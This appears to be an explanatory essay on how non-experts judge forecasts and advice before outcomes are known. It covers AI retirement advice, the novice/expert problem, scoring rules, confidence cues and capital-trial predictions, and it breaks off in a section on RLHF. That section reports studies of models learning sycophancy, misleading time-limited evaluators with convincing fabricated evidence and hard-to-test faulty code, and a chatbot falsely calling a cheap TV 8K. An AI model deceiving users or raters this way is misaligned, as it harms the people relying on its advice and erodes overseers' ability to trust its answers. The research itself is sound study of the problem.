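# Can non-experts judge forecasts and advice before the outcome is known?

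## What a lay evaluator is asked to judge, and when

People usually evaluate a forecast by comparing it with what happened, but many decisions have to be made before the outcome is known. A patient chooses a treatment, a council votes on a flood wall and a worker picks a pension fund years before they learn the result, and most of them could not work out the answer themselves. Philosophers have treated this problem as a question about trust in experts, and statisticians and meteorologists have treated it as a question about how to score predictions. It now also matters to AI developers, who train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, often given long before the consequences of those answers are known. A *lay evaluator* is a person who must judge a forecast or a piece of advice but lacks the expertise to produce it. The *evaluation window* is the period in which she must judge it,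 so later outcomes cannot inform her judgement.

Retirement saving is an ordinary example. The Star's *Feeling 'amateur' at retirement planning, they asked AI for help* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, describes Caitlyn Yingling, a 32-year-old recruiter in Dallas who looked at her workplace retirement account for the first time and found her savings in a fund for people retiring in 2015. "I don't know anything about investing," she told the reporter. With ChatGPT's help, she changed the target year to 2060, when she turns 66. The chatbot then recommended that she raise her share of stocks from 40% to 80%.

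She could check some of this on the spot. Anyone can see that 2015 is the wrong retirement year for a woman of 32. It is much harder to judge whether 80% is the right share of stocks. A human adviser, whom she consulted afterwards through her employer, noticed that the money she had already invested was still in the old fund. The adviser also asked how much she plans to spend in a month and how long she expects to live, which the chatbot had not raised. So the adviser's training helped find gaps in the plan that she had missed, but the adviser could not know how stocks will have performed by 2060 either.

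Many people are in her position, though surveys disagree about how many. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of American and British adults report using AI for financial guidance. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey in which 18% of the American adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools. According to The Star, more than half of the Americans who had acted on such advice told the company Credit Karma that they had made a poor decision or a mistake. They may have been judging results if the advice was about a short-term budget, but if it was about a retirement plan, they could only guess how it would turn out.

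### Two gaps

Yingling lacks the relevant expertise and doesn't yet know the outcome. These two problems are easy to confuse, but an evaluator with only one of them would still have some basis for judgment.

| | Outcome arrives within the evaluation window | Outcome arrives after the window closes |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator has the expertise** | A meteorologist checks a colleague's rain forecast for the next six hours | Economists check a chatbot's retirement advice against theory and simulated lifetimes |
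| **Evaluator lacks the expertise** | A driver watches whether a mechanic's repair gets the car running | A saver decides whether to trust a chatbot's plan for 2060 |

A driver can tell whether a car starts without understanding engines. Choukhmane and colleagues could not wait for people to retire to see how financial advice turned out, so they used a simulation. They asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts seeking advice on spending, saving and investing. They then built a model of working life with random pay, job losses, market returns and deaths, calibrated to historical American data. At each age, they gave a simulated person a prompt from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment, and filled in the simulated person's own figures. They sent the prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and used a second model to turn the reply into amounts to save and invest.

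The exercise produced findings that no client could have reached by reading her own answer. The advice broadly followed standard economic theory, in that nearly everyone who took it built savings above $10,000 by the age of 30, and the share in stocks declined after 45. But it also led simulated people to cut their spending sharply after losing a job even when they had enough money at hand, and to draw down too little of their savings in retirement. The recommended share of stocks rose when the researchers labelled the writer of an otherwise identical prompt as a man. All of this depends on the theory being a good yardstick and on future markets resembling past ones, so expertise makes it easier to judge advice before the outcome is known but doesn't remove the uncertainty.

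Experts can also disagree before the outcome is known. *One Size Fits None* (2026), another paper on AI investment advice, reports that the models' allocations followed the client's stated appetite for risk and largely neglected age, income, time horizon and the need for ready cash. Professional standards require an adviser to consider a client's capacity for risk as well as her willingness to take it. The paper concludes that current models are probably not suitable as financial advisers. Choukhmane and colleagues were less harsh, and found that the advice did respond to age. Both assessments rest on identifiable features of the advice, which a specialist can check now. A client would struggle to spot the fault that *One Size Fits None* describes, because advice that matches her stated appetite for risk is likely to seem well suited to her.

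With both gaps open, people still form opinions, and the experiments give some reason to worry about what those opinions track. Kapadia and colleagues showed 285 American adults advice on eight financial decisions, written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online forum, with the underlying recommendation held constant. Participants rated the planner's style about a third of a standard deviation higher than the AI style on readability, reasoning and fit. (The match in content was not perfect: annotators flagged possibly material extra information in five of the eight sets, mostly in the forum versions.)

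*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory study in which 64 participants played investors with assigned preferences and discussed stocks with an AI adviser. A financial expert had scored each stock from 0 to 3 by how many of the investor's three criteria it met. Participants were more satisfied with an extroverted adviser than with a conscientious one, although the extroverted one gave worse advice. The study judged the advice by the expert's scores, not by the stocks' later earnings, so participants missed a difference in quality that a trained person could already see. The sample is small, and people may take more care with their own money than with an invented investor's.

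### Why time matters to a non-expert

The expertise gap is an old philosophical problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, put the question in its modern form, which he called the novice/2-expert problem. Two supposed experts contradict each other, and a novice has to decide which to trust more. Another specialist could judge them against her own views, but the novice has no views on the subject, or none he trusts enough to use. Goldman also assumes that time, cost or ability will keep the novice from learning the subject before he has to decide, so the problem includes an evaluation window.

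A novice who is given correct answers still lacks an expert's evidence and reasoning. In *Experts*, Grundmann defines an expert as someone who has more evidence about a field than most people, reasons better from it, and is competent enough as a result. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can get the answer to any question by asking a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max's answers are almost always right, but he is still not a mathematician. A person who passes on a good chatbot's answers is in much the same position, because neither would have any way of noticing if his source went wrong.

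The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought this was too pessimistic. He listed five kinds of evidence available to a novice and suggested that the expert's track record may be the best of them. He also raised an objection to relying on track records, asking how someone who cannot judge answers in a field can tell which past answers were right.

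Goldman replies that the same statement can be *esoteric* at one time, meaning that a novice can't find out whether it is true, and *exoteric* at another, meaning that he can. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in the year 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone standing in the street in Santa Fe on the day itself will know. If a forecaster makes many such claims while they are still esoteric, and they keep turning out true, the novice can infer that she has some way of knowing that he lacks, even if he doesn't understand what it is.

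Luck is unlikely to explain a success when there are many possible answers. A doctor who picks a remedy that works from tens of thousands of medicines probably didn't guess, and neither did the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon. But a forecaster who gets one yes-or-no question right may well have guessed.

If the evaluation ends before the outcome is known, the evaluator doesn't have this evidence. The loss is small for the eclipse of 2130, because a novice can rely on astronomers' record of correctly predicting earlier eclipses. Yingling lacks the completed cases she most needs, because nobody has yet followed a chatbot's investment advice for 34 years. Goldman concedes that even existing records are often unavailable to the evaluator. For example, a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

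### Forecasts and advice

The eclipse claim is a *forecast* because it concerns an event that will either happen or not. Yingling received *advice*, which recommends one course of action over another. Advice is harder to judge, even after the fact, because it compares courses of action and we see the result of only the one taken.

In 2060 Yingling will see what she has, but not what she would have had with 40% in stocks. She could use public market returns to work out roughly what the cautious portfolio would have earned, but not how she would have behaved with it, for instance whether she would have saved more each month or sold in fright during a crash. Goldman touches on this point when he says that a novice watching an expert repair a faulty system should see it recover *faster than untreated systems do*. A novice can compare a repaired car or air conditioner with many untreated ones,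 but Yingling has only one working life and so cannot make that comparison.

Another saver in The Star's story, Anim Aweh, ran a mental health practice and asked ChatGPT how she could retire by 45. It referred her to a financial adviser and suggested paying off her $25,000 debt, building an emergency fund and finding passive income. Two years later she had closed the practice, gone back to work as a therapist, begun investing every week and started seeing an adviser regularly. She says she is on track. If she does retire at 45, it will be hard to tell how much the chatbot's advice contributed.

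Following advice can also change the outcome that would have tested it. Suppose a hydrologist warns a town that the river will flood its centre within twenty years, and the council believes her and builds a wall. The centre stays dry, so her forecast turns out to be false, though the centre might well have flooded without the wall. One remedy is to restate the advice as two conditional forecasts, one for the town with a wall and one for the town without. This makes the reasoning explicit, but only the forecast for the option the town chooses can be tested.

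### Scoring a forecast when the outcome arrives

A forecast *resolves* when it becomes known whether the predicted event happened. This requires wording precise enough to check, which long-range forecasts often lack. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, contrasts a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 with a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The first has a clear answer, but the second depends on what one counts as reliable, which waiting won't settle. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check if the available records are inadequate. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the researchers who tried to verify it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15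 and over.

Forecasters who are honest about uncertainty state a probability. A single outcome cannot prove a 70% forecast right or wrong, but it can be used to score the forecast. Brier, who worked at the United States Weather Bureau, introduced the usual score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, the *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are exactly double these and range from 0 to 2.

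Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they thought. Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 and is wondering what probability *q* to announce. Her expected score is

0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)²,

which is lowest when *q* is 0.7. She does best by her own lights if she says what she believes, and a score with that property is a *proper scoring rule*. Without the squares the property disappears. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, she would expect 0.7 − 0.4*q*, and her best move would be to announce that rain was certain.

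*Calibration* is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In an example of Brier's, it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use her forecasts to decide which day to carry an umbrella. Her Brier score is 0.21. Suppose a colleague says 0 on five of the days, all dry, and 0.6 on the other five, three of them wet. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his score is better, at 0.12, and his listeners know they can leave the umbrella at home on the five days he says 0. Open Philanthropy gives a simpler example of calibrated forecasts that don't help, in which a forecaster announces a 50% chance of heads before each toss of a fair coin.

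Statisticians call the missing quality *sharpness*, meaning how far forecasts concentrate on particular outcomes. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) showed that a check on calibration alone can easily miss it. They simulated 10,000 rounds of artificial weather. An ideal forecaster knew the current state of the atmosphere each time, while a "climatological" one ignored it and issued the same broad forecast in every round. A standard check records where each outcome fell within the forecast's predicted range and tests whether those positions are evenly spread. Both forecasters passed, as did two others with errors built into their forecasts. Other theorists had already proved the stronger result that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass some calibration tests. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery therefore recommend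 looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

Gneiting and colleagues define sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone, so a lay evaluator can see it as soon as the forecasts appear. A forecast of 95%, for example, is more confident than one of 60%. Calibration also depends on the outcomes, so until they are known, she can see how confident a forecaster is but not whether that confidence is justified.

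## What lay evaluators go by, and how well it works

A person who cannot judge a forecast can still try to judge the forecaster, and Goldman's five kinds of evidence mostly help with that. A novice can look at the arguments each expert offers, how many other experts agree, the credentials and appraisals each has received from other experts, the interests that might bias each one, and how often each has been right before.

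Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use these criteria and that the criteria often lead them to the right conclusion, but he argues that using them well in a serious dispute takes expertise. Philosophers use the term *epistemic trespassing* for an expert who relies on his own judgment to settle questions in someone else's field, and they regard the results as unreliable. On Levy's view, a novice who decides which climate scientist argues better or has fewer financial conflicts of interest does much the same thing with less training. The objection is stronger against some of the five kinds of evidence than against others.

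### Five kinds of evidence

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises or tell how well they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests that she instead watch how the experts debate. Suppose two hydrologists disagree about whether a river will flood a town. One answers every objection, while the other leaves several unanswered. Even without knowing whether the answers are correct, the novice may infer that the first hydrologist knows the subject better. Goldman puts much less weight on quick and smooth replies, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce those without knowing more.

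Levy thinks this weakness is fatal when the debaters have prepared. He expects them to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. That may be too strong, because a novice can still notice a contradiction or look up a claim about the present. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) summarises Elizabeth Anderson's argument that anyone with internet access and basic research skills can discover that climate-change denialists evade peer review. But checks like these mainly catch careless speakers. The hydrologists can only answer each other with more arguments until the river floods and everyone can see which of them was right.

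Agreement is easier to assess, since a novice can often learn from the news where most experts stand. But experts who agree may not have formed their views independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. An extra expert helps only if she would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Levy points out that dissenters often admit they are outnumbered and argue instead that the majority has given in to groupthink. An outsider can't easily test this charge, because good scientists also rely on one another, and how much they should do so varies by field. A biologist, for example, accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust and becomes less confident in a hypothesis that conflicts with it.

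This is a good reason not to settle a 60–40 split by counting the experts on each side, as Goldman himself says. It is a weaker reason to ignore near-unanimity, which Levy also regards as strong evidence when other things are equal. Forecasts carry an additional risk, because experts who have all learned from the same history can share a mistake that nobody discovers until the outcome is known. Economists who estimate future stock returns from the same century of American prices run this risk.

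Anyone can look up a degree or a university post. Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, because the institution certifies that a trainee has mastered the methods and beliefs that its own experts consider fundamental. A credential is therefore little evidence of whether the field as a whole can do what it claims. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had far more credentials than demonstrated expertise. Levy adds that both sides in a lasting dispute can usually produce impeccable credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported those who set out to cast doubt on climate science.

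Experts can fail to recognise the most accurate people among themselves, as Huang shows with a simulation in *Track Records*. Her simulated scientists estimated how often a biased coin lands heads. They tossed the coin, drew conclusions with varying amounts of error, and averaged in the opinions of the colleagues who had best predicted earlier tosses. Everyone could see everyone's full record. Even so, under a plausible range of conditions, the community ended up less accurate than one whose members ranked each other in the same way but relied only on their own tosses. Reputation also became a poorer guide to who was accurate. Both happened because the scientists settled too early on the opinions of a few colleagues who had done well so far. Huang left out the data and arguments that real scientists also exchange, so her simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often.

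An expert's interests are among the easiest things for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader who knows no oncology can still be more cautious about the company-funded studies. These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to bias, since companies may choose to fund studies of drugs that already look promising.

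Levy replies that each side in a dispute accuses the other of impure motives. Climate scientists depend on grants and care about prestige, and a novice would need inside knowledge to judge whether this distorts their work as much as oil money distorts their opponents' work. That objection is fair when both experts have something to gain, but it doesn't apply to Goldman's simpler case, in which the novice has excellent evidence of bias in one expert and none in the other. If a saver learns that her adviser earns a commission on the fund he recommends, she has good reason to be cautious decades before she retires. The delay makes the commission more worrying, because the adviser collects it long before she can see how the fund did.

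Levy's objection is hardest to make about past records. He grants that records are sometimes easy to read, as when one mechanic repairs more cars than another. But he notes that even then, brake pads that work well don't show that the old ones needed replacing. Experts may also disagree about what happened. Researchers have estimated that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, but there is also evidence that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. A novice who wants to know whether economists were right about a downturn's effects on health won't get a clear answer by looking up the number of deaths.

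Levy also argues that a record clear enough to settle a dispute would already have settled it. This is plausible for disputes about the past, but less so for forecasts. Two people can keep disagreeing about 2060 because the outcome is not yet known, even if one of them has a much better record on last year's questions that anyone can verify. The novice then has to decide whether accuracy on last year's questions is good evidence of accuracy about 2060, and Levy is right that this may require a specialist.

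His broader claim is that the criteria help people extend trust they already have, but can't show whether that trust was well placed to begin with. Someone who trusts universities will trust the scientists they employ, and someone who trusts a contrarian news channel will trust its guests. The claim describes agreement and credentials well, since both consist of other experts' opinions, but it fits a record of public outcomes poorly, because a person who distrusts every university can still see whether the eclipse came on the predicted day. Goldman builds on this by suggesting that experts who have proved themselves in public can vouch for the people they train. The objection therefore doesn't defeat all five criteria, but before the outcome is known, a novice often has to rely on the ones it weakens most.

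Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo note that there is still no systematic empirical account of how novices choose experts. But experiments have tested particular cues, and in a few cases researchers could compare what people thought beforehand with what happened later.

### Confidence

Goldman's list omits the most visible cue, the adviser's confidence. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed college students two fictional financial advisers' estimates of the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in the third his confidence affected how many correct calls they thought he had made. Wake Forest University (2001), describing what appear to be the same experiments, reported that the advisers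 judged 24 stocks and that two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

Price and Stone call this the *confidence heuristic*. It is a reasonable rule when people who know more also sound surer, as they often do, though the link can be weak. But an adviser can easily sound sure without knowing more.

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that a visible mistake can reverse the preference for confidence. In their second experiment, as the British Psychological Society describes it, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. They then found the unconfident witness more credible. In a 2008 follow-up,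 MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they learn how well a particular witness's confidence matches their accuracy.

The mistake in the witness experiment had nothing to do with the accident itself. A lay evaluator may be able to judge a forecaster in a similar way, by checking his confident claims about the present or the recent past. If he is confidently wrong about last year's inflation, she has some evidence about how reliable his confidence is, even though she can't check his forecast of inflation in ten years.

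Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tried to explain why earlier experiments had conflicting results. They asked people to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with a chance of cash prizes for accuracy. After each participant made a first guess, a fictional adviser gave a ten-pound range and said how sure he was. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones about 30%. Half the advisers of each kind were right about the first five photographs, and the other half were wrong about all five.

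In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. They gave the confident adviser an average credibility rating of 4.00 out of 5 if he had been right and 2.23 if he had been wrong. The unconfident adviser got 3.67 and 2.84, so being wrong lowered his rating much less. Accuracy had a large effect on how far people moved their guesses towards the advice, but the researchers detected no effect of confidence.

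A second study, with 377 participants, varied whether people could find out how accurate the adviser was. Some learned it for free, some never learned it, and some could give up one lottery ticket per photograph to find out. A perfect guess earned two tickets. The table gives the average distance participants moved towards the advice, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it completely.

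| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When feedback was free, the difference in how closely people followed the two advisers could have been due to chance. Without feedback, people followed the confident adviser much more closely, and good advice influenced them no more than bad advice. Lay evaluators of a long-range forecast also lack feedback unless they can find other forecasts to check.

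People who could pay for feedback were less likely to buy any if their adviser sounded confident (35%) than if the adviser sounded unconfident (53%). Among those who never paid, a confident adviser moved guesses about twice as far as an unconfident one (0.83 against 0.42), but confidence made no difference among those who did pay. Sah and colleagues warn that people chose whether to pay, so those who paid may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

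People were also more cautious in their ratings than in their behaviour. They rated a confident, accurate adviser lower when they had no feedback than when they had seen him succeed (3.54 against 4.41), but followed his advice about equally closely either way. Most participants were students guessing weights for a small prize, and people may check more carefully when the decision matters more.

According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems to justify certainty. An adviser who makes several predictions can also look more expert by varying how sure she is, even if this lowers her average confidence. A forecaster who knows which questions are hard will vary her confidence, but someone who is guessing can do the same, and listeners can't tell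 them apart until some of the forecasts resolve.

### Students' ratings of teachers

University students rate their teachers at the end of a course, before anyone knows how well it has prepared them for later ones. It is usually hard to compare those ratings with later results, because stronger students may choose different teachers than weaker students do. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its compulsory courses. All sections of a course have the same syllabus and exams. The follow-up courses are also compulsory, so weaker students can't drop out of the comparison by avoiding subjects such as mathematics.

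The two economists used the records of 10,534 students to estimate how much each professor raised students' marks in the professor's own course and in the courses that followed. In introductory calculus, professors whose students did better than expected at first tended to have students who did worse later. Professors whom students rated highly had, on average, raised marks in their own course and lowered them in the next.

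The students' ratings reflected a real difference in how much they had achieved by the end of the course, but this achievement was a misleading sign of what they would be able to do afterwards. Carrell and West suggest that some professors taught to the exam while others gave students a deeper understanding that helped them later. Or students with a less helpful professor may have learned to work harder on their own.

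Here, a professor's qualifications were a better clue to the long-run benefit than a first-year student's own sense of how well the course was going. Professors with more teaching experience and a doctorate produced lower marks in the introductory course but higher marks in later ones.

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found something similar at Bocconi University in Milan, which had also assigned students to classes at random, so the evidence doesn't come only from one military academy. Teachers who improved their students' later marks tended to receive worse evaluations. Both studies used later university marks as the outcome, so neither shows how student ratings relate to success at work or in life.

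### Predictions of dangerousness in capital trials

Texas has required juries to make a forecast before imposing a death sentence. They must find a probability that the defendant would commit further criminal violence and remain a continuing threat to society. Two psychiatrists testified at the sentencing of Thomas Barefoot, who had been convicted of murdering a police officer in 1978. Neither had examined him. They answered hypothetical questions based on the facts of the case, and both said he would be dangerous. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute".

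Barefoot's appeal reached the US Supreme Court as *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). The American Psychiatric Association told the court that psychiatrists' predictions of long-term violence were wrong in about two out of three cases. The court nevertheless allowed such testimony by six votes to three. The majority thought jurors could sort good predictions from bad ones with help from cross-examination and opposing experts. Justice Blackmun dissented, doubting that jurors could properly discount a doctor's testimony. Texas executed Barefoot in 1984, so nobody could find out whether the forecast about him was right.

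The jurors could go by credentials and confidence, and both favoured the psychiatrists. They had no record of how the psychiatrists' earlier predictions had turned out. Opposing experts could have told them about the profession's error rate, but the jurors would then have faced Goldman's problem of two experts who contradict each other.

Krauss and Sales (2001) examined the majority's assumption with mock jurors in *The Effects of Clinical and Scientific Expert Testimony on Juror Decision Making in Capital Sentencing*. Some heard an expert's clinical opinion that the defendant was dangerous, and others heard a prediction based on a statistical instrument, which scores a person on known risk factors. Research has generally found such instruments to be at least as accurate as clinical opinion, but the mock jurors gave more weight to the opinion. Cross-examination and an opposing expert did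 not remove this preference. Mock jurors don't actually sentence anyone to death, so real jurors may deliberate differently.

Follow-ups of real prisoners suggest that the predictions were far too confident. In *Deadly Speculation* (2004), the Texas Defender Service, which represents people facing execution, traced 155 prisoners whom experts had called dangerous at trial. Prison records showed serious assaults by eight of them, about 5%. The organisation has a clear interest in the result, but others can check its count against the records. In *Gazing into the Crystal Ball* (1989), Marquart, Ekland-Olson and Sorensen compared Texas prisoners who had left death row after the courts or the governor changed their sentences with murderers whom juries had spared. They found little difference in violence between the groups, although juries had predicted violence only from the prisoners they sent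 to death row.

The 5% figure may understate how dangerous the men would have been if free, because prison prevents some violence and death row prevents more. But most of them had no prospect of an early release, and a forecaster who makes near-certain predictions about people in that situation should expect far more than 5% of them to commit a serious assault.

### A task on which laypeople beat chance

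Laypeople have some ability to predict results in fields they haven't studied. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology short, plain descriptions of 27 well-known findings. Other researchers had already repeated each study, and participants judged which findings had held up. They were right 59% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and 67% of the time when they were also told how strong the original evidence had been.

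This is evidence against the view that novices can do no better than guess before they see a result. But the task was easier than judging most forecasts. The findings were about how people think and behave, which the participants had a lifetime's experience of. Someone who reads that a trivial change in wording transforms people's moral choices can compare that claim with the people she knows, but she has no such experience of river hydrology or of stock returns over 34 years. The researchers had also turned each finding into a clear yes-or-no question, and nobody was trying to persuade the participants of either answer.

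The extra information helped because an expert could summarise it honestly in a sentence or two. Participants didn't have to calculate the strength of the evidence or decide whether to trust the person reporting it. A saver comparing two retirement plans would benefit from the same kind of summary, but she would probably get it from someone recommending one of the plans. Even with this help, participants were wrong about a third of the time, so their judgement is more useful for deciding which findings to check first than for deciding what to believe.

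### Persuasion by AI

AI systems have made it easier to produce a convincing case. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, June 2026, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford).

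This weakens the first kind of evidence on Goldman's list. A novice who sees one speaker answer every objection infers that he knows more, because that seems the best explanation of his performance. The inference was never safe with trained debaters, but they are few, and they used to need time to prepare a good case on an unfamiliar subject. Now anyone with access to a capable model can get fluent answers to most objections within seconds, whichever side they are on. The novice therefore learns less about a speaker's expertise from how well he debates. She can still learn from the content if an argument points her to a fact she can check herself.

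The preprint's comparisons measure influence, and a persuasive argument can also be right. Someone who changes her mind after talking to an AI system may have heard better evidence than a human would have given her. Donations don't show whether the argument was right either, because giving money to a charity isn't a prediction that can turn out true or false.

In an earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models, and checked the models' factual claims. Models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with information. But the training methods and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so someone who took many factual claims as a sign of knowledge would often have been misled.

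## What happens when an AI is trained on ratings given before the outcome

The training method *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) makes a model more likely to produce answers that people rate highly, so people's ratings of advice affect the advice that others receive later. If people rate advice before its consequences are known, the model learns partly from their guesses about those consequences.

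### From ratings to a trained model

Developers begin with a model that can already write passable answers and have it answer the same question twice. A person reads both answers and picks the better one. Once the developers have thousands of these choices, they train a second model, called the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score. If one answer scores higher than another by *d*, the predicted probability that a person will prefer it is

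1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ),

which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when one answer leads by a point.

The original model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model to produce high-scoring answers more often. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

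This procedure doesn't measure whether an answer was good for the person who followed it. Someone who rates a chatbot's retirement plan as helpful is partly predicting how the plan will turn out, and most of what she knows about it may come from the chatbot. A better plan would get a higher rating, but so would a worse plan that made her more optimistic. Training reinforces whatever raised the rating, even if no developer intended it.

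One familiar result is *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and tell them what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which a bias in people's choices biases the reward model and then changes the trained system's behaviour.

### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes people worse at judging a model's answers. The tasks had known solutions, so the evaluators did not have to wait for an outcome, but their time was limited. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to test a model-written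 program.

The researchers compared the models before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. People accepted the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model based on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
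| Reading, with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators tried at least as hard as before. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In the reading task, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing.

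In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of this to bugs in the training setup. In the reading task, the software cut the stories so short during training that the model usually could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but not for matching the text. In one version of the task, the critics supplied the full story and used a newer model, and correctness rose with the reward. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. Wen replied that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts, and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents.

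The critique shows that these figures are a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary chatbot training. The faulty setup still resembles long-range forecasting in one respect, because someone rating a forecast about 2060 can't look up the answer either. But the reading model often had no way to find the right answer, while a model that advises on retirement has plenty of relevant history to draw on.

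### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the problem with two definitions. The *foresight value* of a conversation is how well the user can expect to do, according to what the evaluator believes after the conversation. The *hindsight value* is how well the user can expect to do according to a model of the world that the conversation has not influenced. If *U*(*s*) is the benefit to the user when the facts are *s*, then

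foresight value = Σ *b*(*s*) *U*(*s*)

hindsight value = Σ *p*(*s*) *U*(*s*)

Here *b*(*s*) is the probability the evaluator assigns to *s* after reading the advice, and *p*(*s*) is the probability the world model assigns to *s*. The full definitions also cover what the user does next and give less weight to later benefits.

In one test case, a simulated customer wants the cheapest television with 8K (very high) resolution. The shop has two 8K sets, for $1,860 and $1,438, and a third set for $1,010 with no resolution listed. Only the chatbot can see these details. A chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation recommended the $1,010 set and falsely described it as 8K.

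Suppose the benefit is 1 if the set meets the customer's need and −1 if it doesn't, and that the conversation leaves her 95% sure that it does. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If a world model estimates the chance at 20%, the hindsight value is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. A more enthusiastic description could raise the 95%, but it wouldn't change the 20%.

Evaluators give a *foresight rating* before they know the outcome, so it depends on their own guess. They give a *hindsight rating* after seeing the outcome, which may be real or simulated. In the television example, a chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended the $1,438 set.

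### The shopping experiment

To test whether the difference matters to real people, Liang and colleagues trained two versions of the same small model, Llama-3-8B, one on foresight ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. They then recruited 200 people in the United States and assigned each to one of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people consulted one version and ten consulted the other.

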